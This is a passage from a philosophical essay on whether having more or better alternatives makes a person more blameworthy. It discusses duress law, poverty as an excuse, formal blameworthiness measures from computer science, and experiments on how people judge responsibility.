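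Critics dispute how to measure the value of such opportunities. *Scanlon on substantive responsibility* attributes to Scanlon the view that a person may have no complaint if her opportunities are of a kind that generally leads people to avoid the harm. The paper proposes looking instead at the outcomes she can achieve by choosing. If frightened clerks hardly ever use the anonymous line, it has little value on the first measure but may have a good deal on the second, because any of them could use it.

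Scanlon gives a separate account of blame, in which attitudes have the main role. Hieronymi (2020), in *Fairness, Sanction, and Condemnation*, shows why a separate account might be needed. Philosophers often say that a sanction is fair only if the person had an adequate opportunity to avoid it, but they rarely ask why, and the reason may not extend to condemnation. Fining the clerk imposes a burden on her, so it is natural to ask whether she could have avoided it. Resenting her indifference to the passengers may require only that she was indifferent. Brink and Nelkin would resist a sharp division between sanction and condemnation, since they regard open reproach as a sanction.

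### When no alternative is acceptable

In *Liberty, Desert and the Market*, the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti says that a choice is not voluntary if and only if the person makes it "because the alternatives which the chooser believes she faces are unacceptable", a definition Bornschein quotes. She is challenging the libertarian assumption that only free markets satisfy the requirement that exchanges be voluntary.

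Each part of the definition matters for the clerk:

- *Because.* The clerk who signs to get home chooses voluntarily even in version 2, since she doesn't sign to avoid dismissal. A clerk who signs out of fear for her job may not.
- *Believes.* If nobody has told the frightened clerk about the anonymous line, its existence doesn't make her choice voluntary.
- *Unacceptable.* Olsaretti, in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, judges this by an objective standard of well-being. Otherwise a man who could tolerate no drink but champagne would have no responsibility for ordering it. Dismissal might fall below the standard for a clerk who would lose her home, but not for one with ample savings.

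The number of alternatives makes no difference if all of them are unacceptable. Alternatives can be unacceptable even when nobody has made a threat. Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, a critical review, quotes Olsaretti's comparison between a man who hands over his money at gunpoint and a worker who accepts any wage to escape severe hardship. She holds that both lack an acceptable alternative. The reviewer objects that this ignores how coercion differs from hardship, since coercion requires someone to do the coercing. That difference may be crucial in deciding whether to complain about the employer, but it seems less important in deciding how much the worker could reasonably have been expected to endure.

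A bigger obstacle to using the test for blame is that Olsaretti designed it to decide when people should bear the bad consequences of their choices. She holds that they should do so only if they chose voluntarily. Suppose a conscientious clerk resigns because she finds it morally unacceptable to sign. Olsaretti allows the moral character of options to affect whether a choice is voluntary, so the resignation could count as non-voluntary. That would be a strange reason to withhold praise, but a good reason not to make the clerk bear the burden of unemployment alone.

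Blame also depends on how bad the alternative is compared with the wrong. Homelessness is unacceptable by almost any standard of well-being. A person who steals bread to avoid it has a strong excuse, but someone who kills a stranger to avoid it has a far weaker one, even if he had no acceptable alternative in Olsaretti's sense. A threshold claim about blame therefore can't use one fixed level of acceptability for every wrong.

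### The defence of duress

English criminal law makes this comparison in its own rough way. In *R v Hasan* (2005), a man charged with burglary said that a drug dealer had threatened to harm him and his family unless he carried it out. The House of Lords, then the highest court, took the opportunity to restate the limits of duress:

1. The threat must be of death or serious injury, to the defendant or to someone close to him or for whom he would reasonably feel responsible.
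2. The threat must have caused the crime directly.
3. A sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing the defendant's relevant characteristics, would have given in too.
4. There was no evasive action that the defendant could reasonably have been expected to take.
5. He did not voluntarily expose himself to the threat.

Murder and attempted murder are excluded, however terrible the threat.

The clerk's defence fails in version 2 because dismissal isn't serious injury. If her manager had instead threatened to have her legs broken, the jury would have to consider whether she could reasonably have gone to the police or called the inspector. Her defence would fail if she could have made one safe call, but it would survive if she had eleven ways to refuse and all of them ended with broken legs. She also couldn't rely on a threat that had no effect on her, so the law matches Olsaretti's view about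 motive.

The exclusion of murder from the defence of duress shows that the defence depends on more than how much choice someone had left. A man who faces death unless he kills has no better options than one who faces death unless he drives a getaway car. Judges have defended the exclusion by arguing that a person should give up his own life rather than take an innocent one. This is a moral judgement about what the law can demand, and most people may be unable to meet that demand.

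### Poverty

Poverty narrows people's options even when nobody threatens them. The American legal scholar Richard Delgado asked in a 1985 article whether criminal law should recognise a defence of severe environmental deprivation, or "rotten social background". The phrase comes from a murder case of the early 1970s, in which the defence argued that a deprived upbringing had left a man unable to control his rage at a racial insult.

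The philosopher Erin Kelly argues more broadly that if blame presupposes that we could reasonably have expected better of someone, we have to take that person's hardships into account. Theories of responsibility commonly require only a minimal capacity for rational choice, but a person can have that capacity and still face obstacles, in her history or psychology, that make it much harder to do what morality requires.

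Poverty can support an excuse in two ways. It can damage a person's capacities, as Delgado's example suggests, or it can make acting honestly a greater hardship, even for someone whose capacities are intact. Imagine two clerks in version 2, one with a year's wages in the bank and the other a month behind on the rent and supporting two children. They have the same two options, but refusing would be a far greater hardship for the second clerk, and if she signs because of that, she seems less blameworthy.

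It is less obvious that the *injustice* of poverty adds to the excuse. A family left destitute by an earthquake may face the same choice between hunger and theft as one left destitute by discrimination, and Brink and Nelkin's treatment of natural forces suggests that both have equally good excuses. Injustice may instead affect who is entitled to blame them. *What Is an Excuse?* compares a greedy wife who kills her husband with a battered wife who does the same. People may feel less entitled to blame the battered wife partly because objectionable features of relations between men and women make such abuse easier. She may also have an excuse of her own. On Scanlon's account, a society that provides only miserable choices may also be in a poor position to impose the consequences, even on people who are blameworthy.

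The usual objection to excusing poor offenders is that most poor people don't commit crimes. This shows that people can obey the law under the same pressure, and excusing the offenders seems to insult everyone who did obey it.

However, a pressure can be strong even if most people resist it. Suppose that 2% of financially comfortable people would commit a certain theft, and that 10% would if they were poor. Poverty would then multiply the number of thieves by five, even though 90% of the poor would still refrain. A partial excuse grants that the offender could have done better, and implies only that doing so was harder for him. That difficulty is also a reason to give more credit to those who managed it.

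The objection does show that a person's income alone can't establish an excuse. "People in the same position" often differ in ways that matter, such as whether they have a sister who could lend them money. We would need to know what alternatives this person had and whether the burdens of those alternatives influenced his choice. Need may help to excuse a father who steals food, but it does little to excuse him for beating up a neighbour, unless hardship also damaged his self-control. We must also consider the victims, many of whom are poor themselves, when we judge the excuse.

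### People who narrow their own options

A person may lack a good alternative because of something he did earlier. Tom, for example, got drunk before he threw his punch. Earlier choices also matter when a person's remaining options are merely costly.

Suppose the clerk in version 3 disconnects the anonymous line on Monday so that on Friday she can say that refusing would have meant losing her job. This doesn't excuse her, because she deliberately created the situation she uses as an excuse. A clerk who took a job with a company notorious for forging safety records was reckless at worst, and her earlier choice may weaken her excuse without removing it. A clerk who took on a large mortgage, with no reason to expect such a demand, also made it harder to refuse, but it would be harsh to hold the mortgage against her. How much an earlier choice weakens an excuse depends on how clearly the clerk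 could have foreseen that she was giving up a way to avoid wrongdoing, and how good her reasons were for giving it up.

The law makes coarser distinctions. Brink and Nelkin report that the Model Penal Code, which American lawyers drafted as a guide for state legislatures, denies the defence of duress to people who were responsible for being under it. In *Hasan*, the majority held that a defendant loses the defence if he chose to associate with criminals when he foresaw, or ought to have foreseen, a risk of being compelled by threats of violence. He can then be convicted as if nobody had threatened him, although failing to foresee a threat is usually a much smaller fault than the crime.

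Baroness Hale disagreed with part of this. She pointed out that a battered wife may know that her husband will use violence to make her cook and clean. Hale thought the wife should still have the defence if he later uses the same threats to make her shoplift or commit perjury.

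## Formal measures of blameworthiness

A jury that hears a plea of duress must compare, without a formula, what a safer course would have achieved with what it would have demanded of the defendant. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several formulas for responsibility and blame, partly so that autonomous systems can assess moral responsibility. Whatever their faults, these formulas specify how an agent's blame changes, if at all, when she gains an option.

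### Scoring the best alternative

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, score how blameworthy an act is for a particular bad outcome. Let a be the act, a′ an alternative and φ the outcome. Pr(φ | a) is the probability of φ if the agent does a, and c(a) is the expected cost of a, which can include effort, time, distress and danger. They calculate the score in three steps:

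1. Find how much less likely the alternative would have made the outcome: δ(a, a′) = max(0, Pr(φ | a) − Pr(φ | a′)). An alternative that would have made the outcome more likely gets 0.
2. Discount this for any extra cost: d(a, a′) = δ(a, a′) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N. N is a constant greater than the cost of any option, and a larger N gives cost less weight.
3. Take the largest d(a, a′) over all the alternatives. This is the degree of blameworthiness of a for φ.

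Without the discount, Bob would get the highest possible score, 1, for letting Tom die, even if he could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life.

Suppose that signing the form leaves a 0.5 probability of an accident and costs the clerk nothing. Refusing would reduce the probability to 0.1 at a cost of 60, because she would lose her job. Reporting the form to the inspector, who is sometimes slow to act, would reduce it to 0.2 at a cost of 10. With N = 100:

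- Refusing scores (0.5 − 0.1) × (100 − 60)/100 = 0.16.
- Reporting scores (0.5 − 0.2) × (100 − 10)/100 = 0.27.

Her blameworthiness is therefore 0.27. With N = 1000, refusing scores 0.4 × 0.94 = 0.376 and reporting scores 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297, so refusing now determines her blameworthiness, which is 0.376. The two alternatives tie at N = 210.

| Alternatives to signing | Score with N = 100 | Score with N = 1000 |
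|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0.16 | 0.376 |
| Refuse in any of eleven ways | 0.16 | 0.376 |
| Refuse, or report | 0.27 | 0.376 |
| Refuse in any of eleven ways, or report | 0.27 | 0.376 |
| Refuse, report, or falsify more records | 0.27 | 0.376 |

Adding ten duplicates of the option to refuse does not change an agent's blameworthiness, and neither does adding a worse option, so the measure is a version of the best-alternative claim. But which alternative is best depends on N. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation and admit that how much cost should reduce blame is somewhat subjective, so choosing N requires a moral judgement that the formula does not help to make. For example, someone who thinks a clerk should give up her job to prevent an accident will choose a large N, and the formula then implies that having the reporting line makes the clerk no more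 blameworthy.

The score also leaves out motive. With N = 100, a clerk whose only alternative is to refuse gets 0.16 whether she signs because she fears for her job or because she wants to get home, although in the second case she has a much weaker claim to the discount. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately and treat blameworthiness, causation and intention as ingredients of a fuller judgement of moral responsibility. The score doesn't directly measure how bad the outcome is either. With the same probabilities, costs and N, an act gets the same score for a death as for a delayed lift. In Tiffany's formula, the score would have to be part of R, with W supplied separately.

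### What one more option does to the score

Suppose the agent has done a, and let m be her score given the alternatives she had. If she had also had an option b, with the probabilities, the other costs and N unchanged, her score would be the larger of m and d(a, b). Adding b therefore can't lower her score, and raises it only if b scores higher than every alternative she already had.

The score also can't exceed Pr(φ | a). Since no probability is below 0, δ(a, a′) is at most Pr(φ | a). Costs are never negative and N is greater than all of them, so the discount factor is more than 0 and at most 1, and no d(a, a′) can exceed Pr(φ | a) either. However many options the clerk gains, her score for the accident can't exceed 0.5. It would reach 0.5 only if some alternative would have ruled out an accident at no extra cost.

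On this measure, adding an option never makes an agent less blameworthy, which gives the counting claim some support. But most added options don't make her more blameworthy, and the claim says that every one does.

The proof assumes that N stays the same, but a very costly option can require a larger N. Suppose the clerk could also chain herself to the lift doors, which would reduce the probability of an accident to 0.1 at a cost of 300. N must exceed every cost, so it can no longer be 100. With N = 301, chaining herself to the doors scores only about 0.001, but refusing now scores 0.32, so her blameworthiness rises from 0.27 to 0.32 because of an option nobody would expect her to take. This looks like a flaw in the formula, and the obvious repair is to set a large N for each type of situation before listing anyone's options.

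A new option can also make the others harder to find. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count mental effort as a cost, so if the reporting line is hidden among many useless options, reporting might cost 30 instead of 10. Its score would then fall to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the clerk would be less blameworthy.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure praise differently from blame, by comparing the act with a default, such as doing nothing. If they compared it with every alternative, Bob would get full credit for Tom's survival when he could have shot Tom but left him alone. They also consider the least effort with which the agent could have achieved as much, so that nobody earns extra praise by choosing a needlessly hard route. If the default and the agent's intentions stay the same, adding an option can lower her praise by providing an easier route, but can't raise it.

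### Whose probabilities, and which outcome

The clerk might sincerely think that brake tests are a formality and that an accident is equally unlikely whatever she does. If we use her own probabilities, δ is 0 for every alternative and she isn't blameworthy at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't think we should always use the agent's probabilities. A drunk driver may feel sure he will get home safely, and a lazy doctor may not have read a drug's warning. In such cases they would use the probabilities the person ought to have had, and their formula works with whichever probabilities we think appropriate.

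This choice also determines how the formula treats a Frankfurt case. The clerk with the idle device in her brain thinks she could refuse, so the device makes no difference to her score if we use her own probabilities, as Frankfurt would expect. But if we use the probabilities of someone who knows about the device, every attempt to refuse ends with a signature, so δ is 0 and she isn't blameworthy. Using the formula can't resolve the dispute over such cases, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set aside by assuming that agents always have choices.

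Whoever builds the model decides which options to list. Under the paper's definition of intention, nobody intends an act that was the only one possible. So whether a man with a gun to his head intends to hand over the money depends on whether the model lists letting himself be shot as an option.

The score depends just as much on how we describe the outcome. Suppose six people will die unless an agent pulls a lever, and pulling it would give one of them a 0.8 chance of survival but do nothing for the other five. If pulling the lever costs nothing extra, an agent who doesn't pull it scores 0.8 for that person's death and 0 for the other five. This seems right, and it resembles how a prosecutor decides which harms to charge someone with. But if we choose "the clerk signs a false form" as the outcome, its probability is 1 if she signs and 0 if she refuses or reports. With N = 100, reporting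 then scores 0.9, over three times her score for the accident.

Dividing an act into outcomes can also lead us to blame someone who did nothing wrong. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and an agent diverts it onto a track where it kills one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count her as fully blameworthy for that one death, though they add that she didn't intend it and that most people think it reasonable to divert the trolley. They come closer to measuring how much the agent's choice raised the probability of a particular harm. How much blame she deserves also depends on whether she acted wrongly.

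### Passing over several good alternatives

Taking the maximum seems to ignore how many options the agent had. A second clerk, for example, could report the form by telephone, through a locked box that the inspector empties every night, or to a safety officer down the corridor. All three routes are equally effective and equally easy. Her score is still 0.27, the same as if she had only the telephone, but some people will think that ignoring three easy routes is worse than ignoring one.

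Adding up the scores would reflect that thought, but it would also count duplicates. The clerk's total would be 0.43 if she could report or refuse in one way, and 2.03 if she had eleven ways of refusing, though no blameworthy act is supposed to score more than 1. Averaging avoids large totals but creates a worse problem, because she can become less blameworthy for signing if she could have done more harm. With one way of refusing and the option to report, her average is 0.215. It drops to 0.143 if she could also have falsified more records, which scores 0.

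I think we can keep the maximum despite this objection, because we are rarely sure how hard an alternative would have been for someone. Perhaps the second clerk is terrified of telephones, so a call would have a cost of 50 for her and score only 0.15. Her fear could partly excuse her if the telephone were her only way of reporting, but it doesn't explain why she ignored the locked box. The extra routes therefore matter only as evidence that at least one was easy for her.

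### Definitions that answer yes or no

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, build a logic on the principle of alternative possibilities. They call an agent or group blamable for an outcome if the outcome happened and the agent or group had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. In their example, a grandfather left his gun where a four-year-old could reach it, and the child shot and killed a cousin. Leaving the gun out might have done no harm, but locking it away would have guaranteed that the child couldn't fire it, so the grandfather is blamable for the death.

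One such strategy is enough to meet the threshold, which is demanding because the strategy must guarantee prevention. The clerk isn't blamable for the accident, because refusing leaves a 0.1 probability of it and reporting leaves 0.2. She is blamable for signing a false form, since she could certainly have avoided it. Adding to her own options can make her blamable if a new option would guarantee prevention, but it can never clear her. By this definition, she would also be blamable for failing to press a secret key combination that was sure to stop the form. A stricter version would require her to know that she had such a strategy and what it was.

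Two of the logic's axioms show how little else affects blame. Naumov and Tao's Fairness axiom implies that if an agent is blamable for an outcome on one occasion in a game, she is blamable for it on every occasion when it happens, whatever her motives. Their Monotonicity axiom makes any group blamable if a smaller group within it is, so a blamable pair and a bystander together form a blamable group. Under the definition, a group can also be blamable when none of its members is, as when an accident was avoidable only if two people acted together. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) studies responsibility gaps in decisions that several agents take one after another.

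A less demanding test comes from Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, who hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if:

1. her conduct resulted from a suitably autonomous choice;
2. her conduct was a causal factor in the outcome;
3. she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

To test for causation, some formal measures of blameworthiness use the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act counts as a causal factor if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together guaranteed the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have guaranteed it alone. If three walkers lift a tree trunk that takes two to lift, each is a causal factor, because each belongs to a pair that was strong enough.

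To make the third condition precise, they define an act's *avoidance potential* for an outcome. A play is a combination of acts, one for each person involved. An act's avoidance potential is the number of plays containing it in which the others' acts are feasible and the agent is not a causal factor in the outcome. The others' acts are feasible if, combined, they are part of some equilibrium, a combination that rational people might choose. The agent is responsible if her act was a causal factor and some *eligible* alternative, one we could reasonably demand of her, had a higher avoidance potential.

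Suppose two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment, and the second was certain to shoot no matter what the first did. For the first sniper, shooting has an avoidance potential of 0 and holding fire has a potential of 1, because if he had held fire he would not have been a cause of the death, even though the victim would still have died. He is therefore responsible for a death he couldn't have prevented. By contrast, a driver who gives up his car to an armed hijacker is not responsible for the bank robbery that follows, because resisting was not an eligible alternative.

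This is also a threshold claim, because once the agent has one eligible alternative with a high avoidance potential, a second adds nothing. The definition counts combinations of acts, including what other people might do, rather than the agent's options. Braham and van Hees say they are not measuring amounts of responsibility, but they think the avoidance potential would be a natural basis for doing so.

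Counting plays brings back the problem of individuating options. Suppose Ann's act would avoid causing a harm only if her colleague stays at home, and her alternative would avoid causing it only if he comes to work. Each has an avoidance potential of 1, so Ann isn't responsible. But if he could come by bus or by car and we count these separately, the alternative has a potential of 2 and Ann becomes responsible. The published version, Braham and van Hees (2012), keeps avoidance potential central. Slides from Utrecht University (2019) present that version's third condition as depending on what the agent believed. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) restates the condition as a comparison of probabilities, requiring the agent to believe that some alternative was less likely to cause the outcome. This avoids Ann's problem, because dividing an event into smaller ones doesn't change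 its total probability.

### Preventing a harm and not causing it

Beckers tests the probabilistic version on a bomb with two switches and three detonators. One detonator works if only the first switch is on, another works if only the second switch is on, and the third works whenever the first switch is on. An assassin thinks there is a 0.6 probability that his accomplice will turn on the first switch. He turns on the second, which makes an explosion certain. The accomplice does nothing, and the bomb explodes.

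The assassin raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, so he is surely responsible. But by his own estimate, he also reduced the probability that *he* would cause it from 0.6 to 0.4. Leaving his switch off would have been a redundant cause of the explosion whenever the accomplice acted, whereas turning it on would be a cause only if the accomplice did nothing. He is therefore not blameworthy under the test of whether he could have been less likely to cause the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's comparison gives the right result here, but under it a sniper who is certain that someone else will fire is not blameworthy either, since nothing he does affects the probability of the death.

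Beckers combines the two tests. On his definition, an agent who caused an outcome is responsible if, as far as she believed, some alternative would have made it less likely. She is also responsible if some alternative would have left it equally likely but made her less likely to cause it. To measure the degree of responsibility, he compares her act with the alternative that makes the outcome least likely, using the probability of her causing it to break ties. The degree is the difference in the probability of the outcome, plus a weight α times any reduction in the probability of her causing it.

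On this measure, gaining a better option can make an agent less responsible. Suppose that signing has a 0.4 probability of causing an accident, that refusing would never cause one, and that α is 1. Beckers's measure ignores cost, so refusing is the best alternative and the clerk's degree of responsibility is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Now suppose she could also repair the brakes herself. This would remove the existing faults but leave a 0.099 probability of an accident, which she would have caused. Since 0.099 is less than the 0.1 probability of an accident if she refuses, repairing becomes the best alternative, and her degree falls to 0.401 + 0.301 = 0.702. It is hard to believe that she is less responsible for signing because she had another option, which she didn't take and which was barely safer than refusing. Beckers is measuring responsibility, which he treats as necessary for blame, and he leaves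 costs to a later account of blame.

### Several agents

The number of people who contribute to an outcome can matter even if the number of options each has does not. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, set a cause's degree of responsibility at 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on it. In an election won 6–5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five others would have to change before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

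Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility she should expect to have given what she knows, or perhaps what she ought to know. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle is loaded, the man holding it has a responsibility of 1 and the others have none. But since nobody knows which rifle is loaded, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If three clerks sign a lift form and any one signature would be enough to approve it, each has a responsibility of 1/3 for the approval. Giving one clerk ten more ways to refuse doesn't change that figure. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the merits of alternative acts, and say that a moral judgement would need both.

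Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score can assign almost no blame to any member of a group that causes harm together. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe a lake with 100 fishermen, where all the fish will die if at least ten fishermen overfish. They all overfish, and the fish die. Each fisherman's score is close to 0 because he expected at least ten others to overfish and so thought his own restraint would make almost no difference.

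Friedenberg and Halpern first score the group as a whole. They calculate how much a feasible attempt to coordinate would have lowered the probability of the outcome, discount that for the burden of coordinating, and use the attempt with the highest score. Fishermen who could easily have agreed on a catch limit have a lot of blame as a group for overfishing, while fishermen who share no language may have almost none. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the blame among individuals using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages how much each member adds to the group's blameworthiness on joining, over every possible order in which the members could join.

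With this method, one person's new option can reduce another's blame. Suppose two fishermen could save the lake without giving anything up, but only by acting together. The pair scores 1 and either alone scores 0, so each man's share of the blame is 0.5. If the first fisherman then gains a way to save the lake by himself, also without giving anything up, his share rises to 1 and the second fisherman's falls to 0. An agent's own new option can't lower his share if everything else stays fixed, because it can only raise the scores of groups that include him.

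Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, also use the Shapley value. They divide the probability of the outcome given what everyone did, minus the lowest probability the agents could have achieved together. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. If they had braked, one would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the other with 0.6. The lowest crash probability they could have achieved was therefore 0.12, the chance that both would fail, which leaves 0.88 to divide. The car with the better chance of stopping gets 0.64 and the other gets 0.24. Both cars had two options, so their shares differ only because braking was more likely to work for one than for the other.

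Their measure has no term for cost, so it would give the clerk 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 even if refusing meant losing her home as well as her job. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility, though they hope their approach will contribute to that work. To use their number as a degree of blame, someone would have to add a discount like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's and again decide how much weight to give cost.

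## How people judge agents with few or many options

On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score, gaining a duplicate or worse option doesn't make an agent more blameworthy. Experiments can test whether people judge the same way, but most of the relevant ones compare someone who had a choice with someone who had none, so they can't show whether people blame an agent with twenty options more than one with two.

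### One, two, four or six actions

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, come closest to testing the counting claim. They put 274 people in charge of a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of the drone running into trouble, such as bad weather. A signal prompted them to take over, and ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving one group with six options and the others with four, two or one. Participants had up to seven seconds to select an action or reject them all.

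In the first nine flights, the system left the correct action available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7. People with one action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly. The number of actions also affected how much people thought they had caused the crash and how well they thought they understood it.

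If the counting claim were true of felt responsibility, it should have kept rising from two actions to six. The threshold claim and the best-alternative claim both predict the pattern that Faas and colleagues found. The system removed the least suitable actions first, so people with six actions had four more than people with two, but no better ones. To separate these two claims, an experiment would have to add a better option, like the clerk's anonymous call.

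Even the people with one action had two options by the definition used here, because they could reject it. They seldom did, and across all the groups participants rejected every action offered in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejecting was a "pseudo-choice", since it couldn't get the drone out of trouble. If so, a second option made people feel more responsible only when it seemed that it might work. The researchers worry that designers could exploit this by giving the human overseer of an automated system useless options, so that someone seems answerable when things go wrong.

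The study measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how much others would blame them. The questionnaire also asked participants how much they were to blame, but the paper reports no result for that question. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so participants with several available actions may have felt responsible because they wrongly believed that a different choice would have saved the drone. Those with only one available action had been following a system that was right nine times in a row, and they may have felt that the mistake was the system's.

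The lack of a significant difference between two, four and six actions also does not show that the groups felt equally responsible. The researchers recruited enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. The paper is inconsistent about the AI system. According to the abstract, the number of actions did not change how responsible participants thought the AI was, but the results section reports that it did (p < .01), with a significant difference between the groups with one action and six.

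One older finding does suggest that the number of options matters beyond two. Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, gave people one, three or seven buttons to choose from, each of which produced a tone. People tend to judge a voluntary action and its result to be closer together in time than they are. Psychologists use this effect, called intentional binding, as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action. The effect was weakest with one button and strongest with seven. But nobody did anything wrong by pressing a button, and as the review *Social Agency as a continuum* points out, the experiment didn't ask participants directly about their sense of agency. The number of options may affect how an action feels to the person performing it without affecting how responsible she thinks she is.

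### Blaming someone who had no alternative

In other experiments, people judge someone else. Turri, in *Compatibilism and Incompatibilism in Social Cognition*, gave American participants short stories in which someone fails to do something good. A woman doesn't give an excellent employee a good evaluation, a man doesn't warn people in a park about his violent dog, and a man doesn't rescue a child from a shallow pond. In one version of each story, the condition of the person's brain makes it "literally impossible" to do the good thing, and in the other it is possible. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the person was blameworthy. Turri also gave participants a story in which a man does rescue the child, and asked them about credit for the rescue.

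| Judgement | Acting otherwise impossible | Acting otherwise possible |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for withholding the evaluation | 4.21 | 5.51 |
| Blame for not warning about the dog | 3.82 | 5.82 |
| Blame for not rescuing the child | 3.24 | 6.02 |
| Credit for rescuing the child | 6.00 | 6.18 |

People blamed the agent much less when there was no alternative, but they didn't fully excuse anyone. In the first two stories, the average blame rating was indistinguishable from the scale's midpoint of 4, even when Turri included only participants who put the chance of the good act at zero. Credit hardly changed, which is roughly what we would expect from Susan Wolf's asymmetry between praise and blame.

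These results seem to support the threshold claim, but they have the weakness that Frankfurt found in the usual examples. The brain condition that removes the woman's alternative presumably also explains why she withholds the evaluation. A defender of the actual-causes claim can therefore say that participants excused her because of what caused her to withhold it. Testing the threshold claim separately would require a story in which something like the clerk's idle device removes the woman's alternatives without influencing her.

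Turri also asked whether the woman "had a moral responsibility" to give the good evaluation, and people agreed about equally whether or not it was possible (5.22 and 5.32). He concludes that people think someone can be morally responsible without having an alternative. But in ordinary English the phrase suggests a duty, so the participants may instead have been rejecting the principle that "ought" implies "can", which is a premise of one of the main arguments that blame requires an alternative.

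A person who says she had "no choice" might mean that she never decided anything, or that she decided but nothing else was open to her. Shepard and O'Grady (2016), in *What kinds of alternative possibilities are required of the folk concept(s)*, told people about Stephanie, who agrees to go on a camping trip. In one version the trip has already been cancelled, though she doesn't know it. The cancellation made no difference to whether people thought she *made* a choice to go, but it made them less inclined to say she *had* one. Shepard and O'Grady also describe a study by Ogletree and colleagues, which again compares some choice with none. Its participants blamed a student more for bad grades if he had chosen to live in a noisy dormitory than if he "had no choice".

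### Better and worse alternatives

Other researchers have kept the number of options the same and varied how good they are. *It's not what you did, it's what you could have done*, a draft manuscript by Bernhard, LeBaron and Phillips (2021), describes a contestant on a television show who must survive for a month on a desert island. The producers offer him three items, and he has to leave one behind. In one version the items are a ring, a stuffed animal and an axe. In the other they are a ring, an axe and a fishing pole. He leaves the ring in both versions. Participants then rate how strongly they agree that he *had to* leave it.

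The man who leaves a ring behind has three options in each version. In the first, leaving the stuffed animal would have been just as sensible, but in the second, both alternatives mean giving up something he needs. Across four studies, Bernhard and colleagues found that people were more inclined to think an agent acted freely when the alternatives seemed normal, meaning good or usual things to do, even when the act itself was the same. The result fits the best-alternative claim well, but participants judged whether the man was forced, not whether he was to blame, and leaving a ring behind isn't blameworthy in either version.

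Moral disapproval also affects which alternatives people take seriously. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe, in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, discuss a captain whose ship will sink in a storm unless he makes it lighter. In one version he throws his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and in another he throws his wife overboard. Earlier research found that people are less willing to say he was forced to act when he throws his wife, although the danger is the same in both versions. Phillips and colleagues suggest that people see keeping the wife aboard as a more relevant possibility than keeping the cargo, which makes the captain seem freer.

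To check the direction of the effect, they took the morally neutral version and asked some participants to write a paragraph about what else the captain could have done, while others summarised the story. The first group thought he was less forced to act as he did. A further study indicated that thinking about an alternative has this effect only when people regard it as relevant. This would explain why listing the clerk's forty choices of pen doesn't make her look any freer to refuse.

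In *Human vs. LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments*, Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger found that participants blamed an agent more after considering options generated by a large language model than after coming up with options themselves. They attribute the difference to the kind of options on the two lists. The result matters for the counting claim because the agent's situation was the same in both conditions and only the judges' view of it differed. But the findings appear in a 2025 conference abstract that does not report the number of participants or the size of the effect. The abstract also describes the sets of options that language models generate as broader, but does not report whether the lists in the experiment were equally long, so the number of options may also have contributed to the difference.

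The extra blame could be an improvement if the model reminded people of real alternatives they had overlooked, or unfair if it suggested things the agent couldn't have done. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gives some reason to worry about unfairness. It compares ways out of moral dilemmas written by people with those written by language models. The models' suggestions generally got higher quality ratings, but there was a trade-off between quality and feasibility. An alternative that sounds excellent but isn't feasible would make an agent look worse than she is.

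### Choices that make no difference

Some people seem to hold others responsible for a choice even when the alternative was worthless. Cappelen, Fest and colleagues (2016), in *Choice and personal responsibility*, had 422 students in Norway unscramble sentences for half an hour, after which a lottery gave each of them either 800 kroner or nothing. Each student then acted as a spectator for two others, one who had won and one who had lost, and could transfer any amount from the winner to the loser. There were three versions of the lottery:

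- Base: the workers made no choice, and a ball from an urn determined their pay.
- Nominal choice: each worker first picked yellow or green as the winning colour, and the urn held equal numbers of each.
- Forced choice: each worker could enter the lottery, worth 400 kroner on average, or take 25 kroner for certain. Only four of 137 took the 25 kroner.

The researchers measured inequality as the gap between the two final incomes divided by their total, so 0 means an equal split and 1 means the winner kept everything. The average was about 0.20 in the base version, 0.32 with a forced choice and 0.37 with a nominal choice. The share of spectators who split the money equally fell from 67% in the base version to 47% with a forced choice and 42% with a nominal choice.

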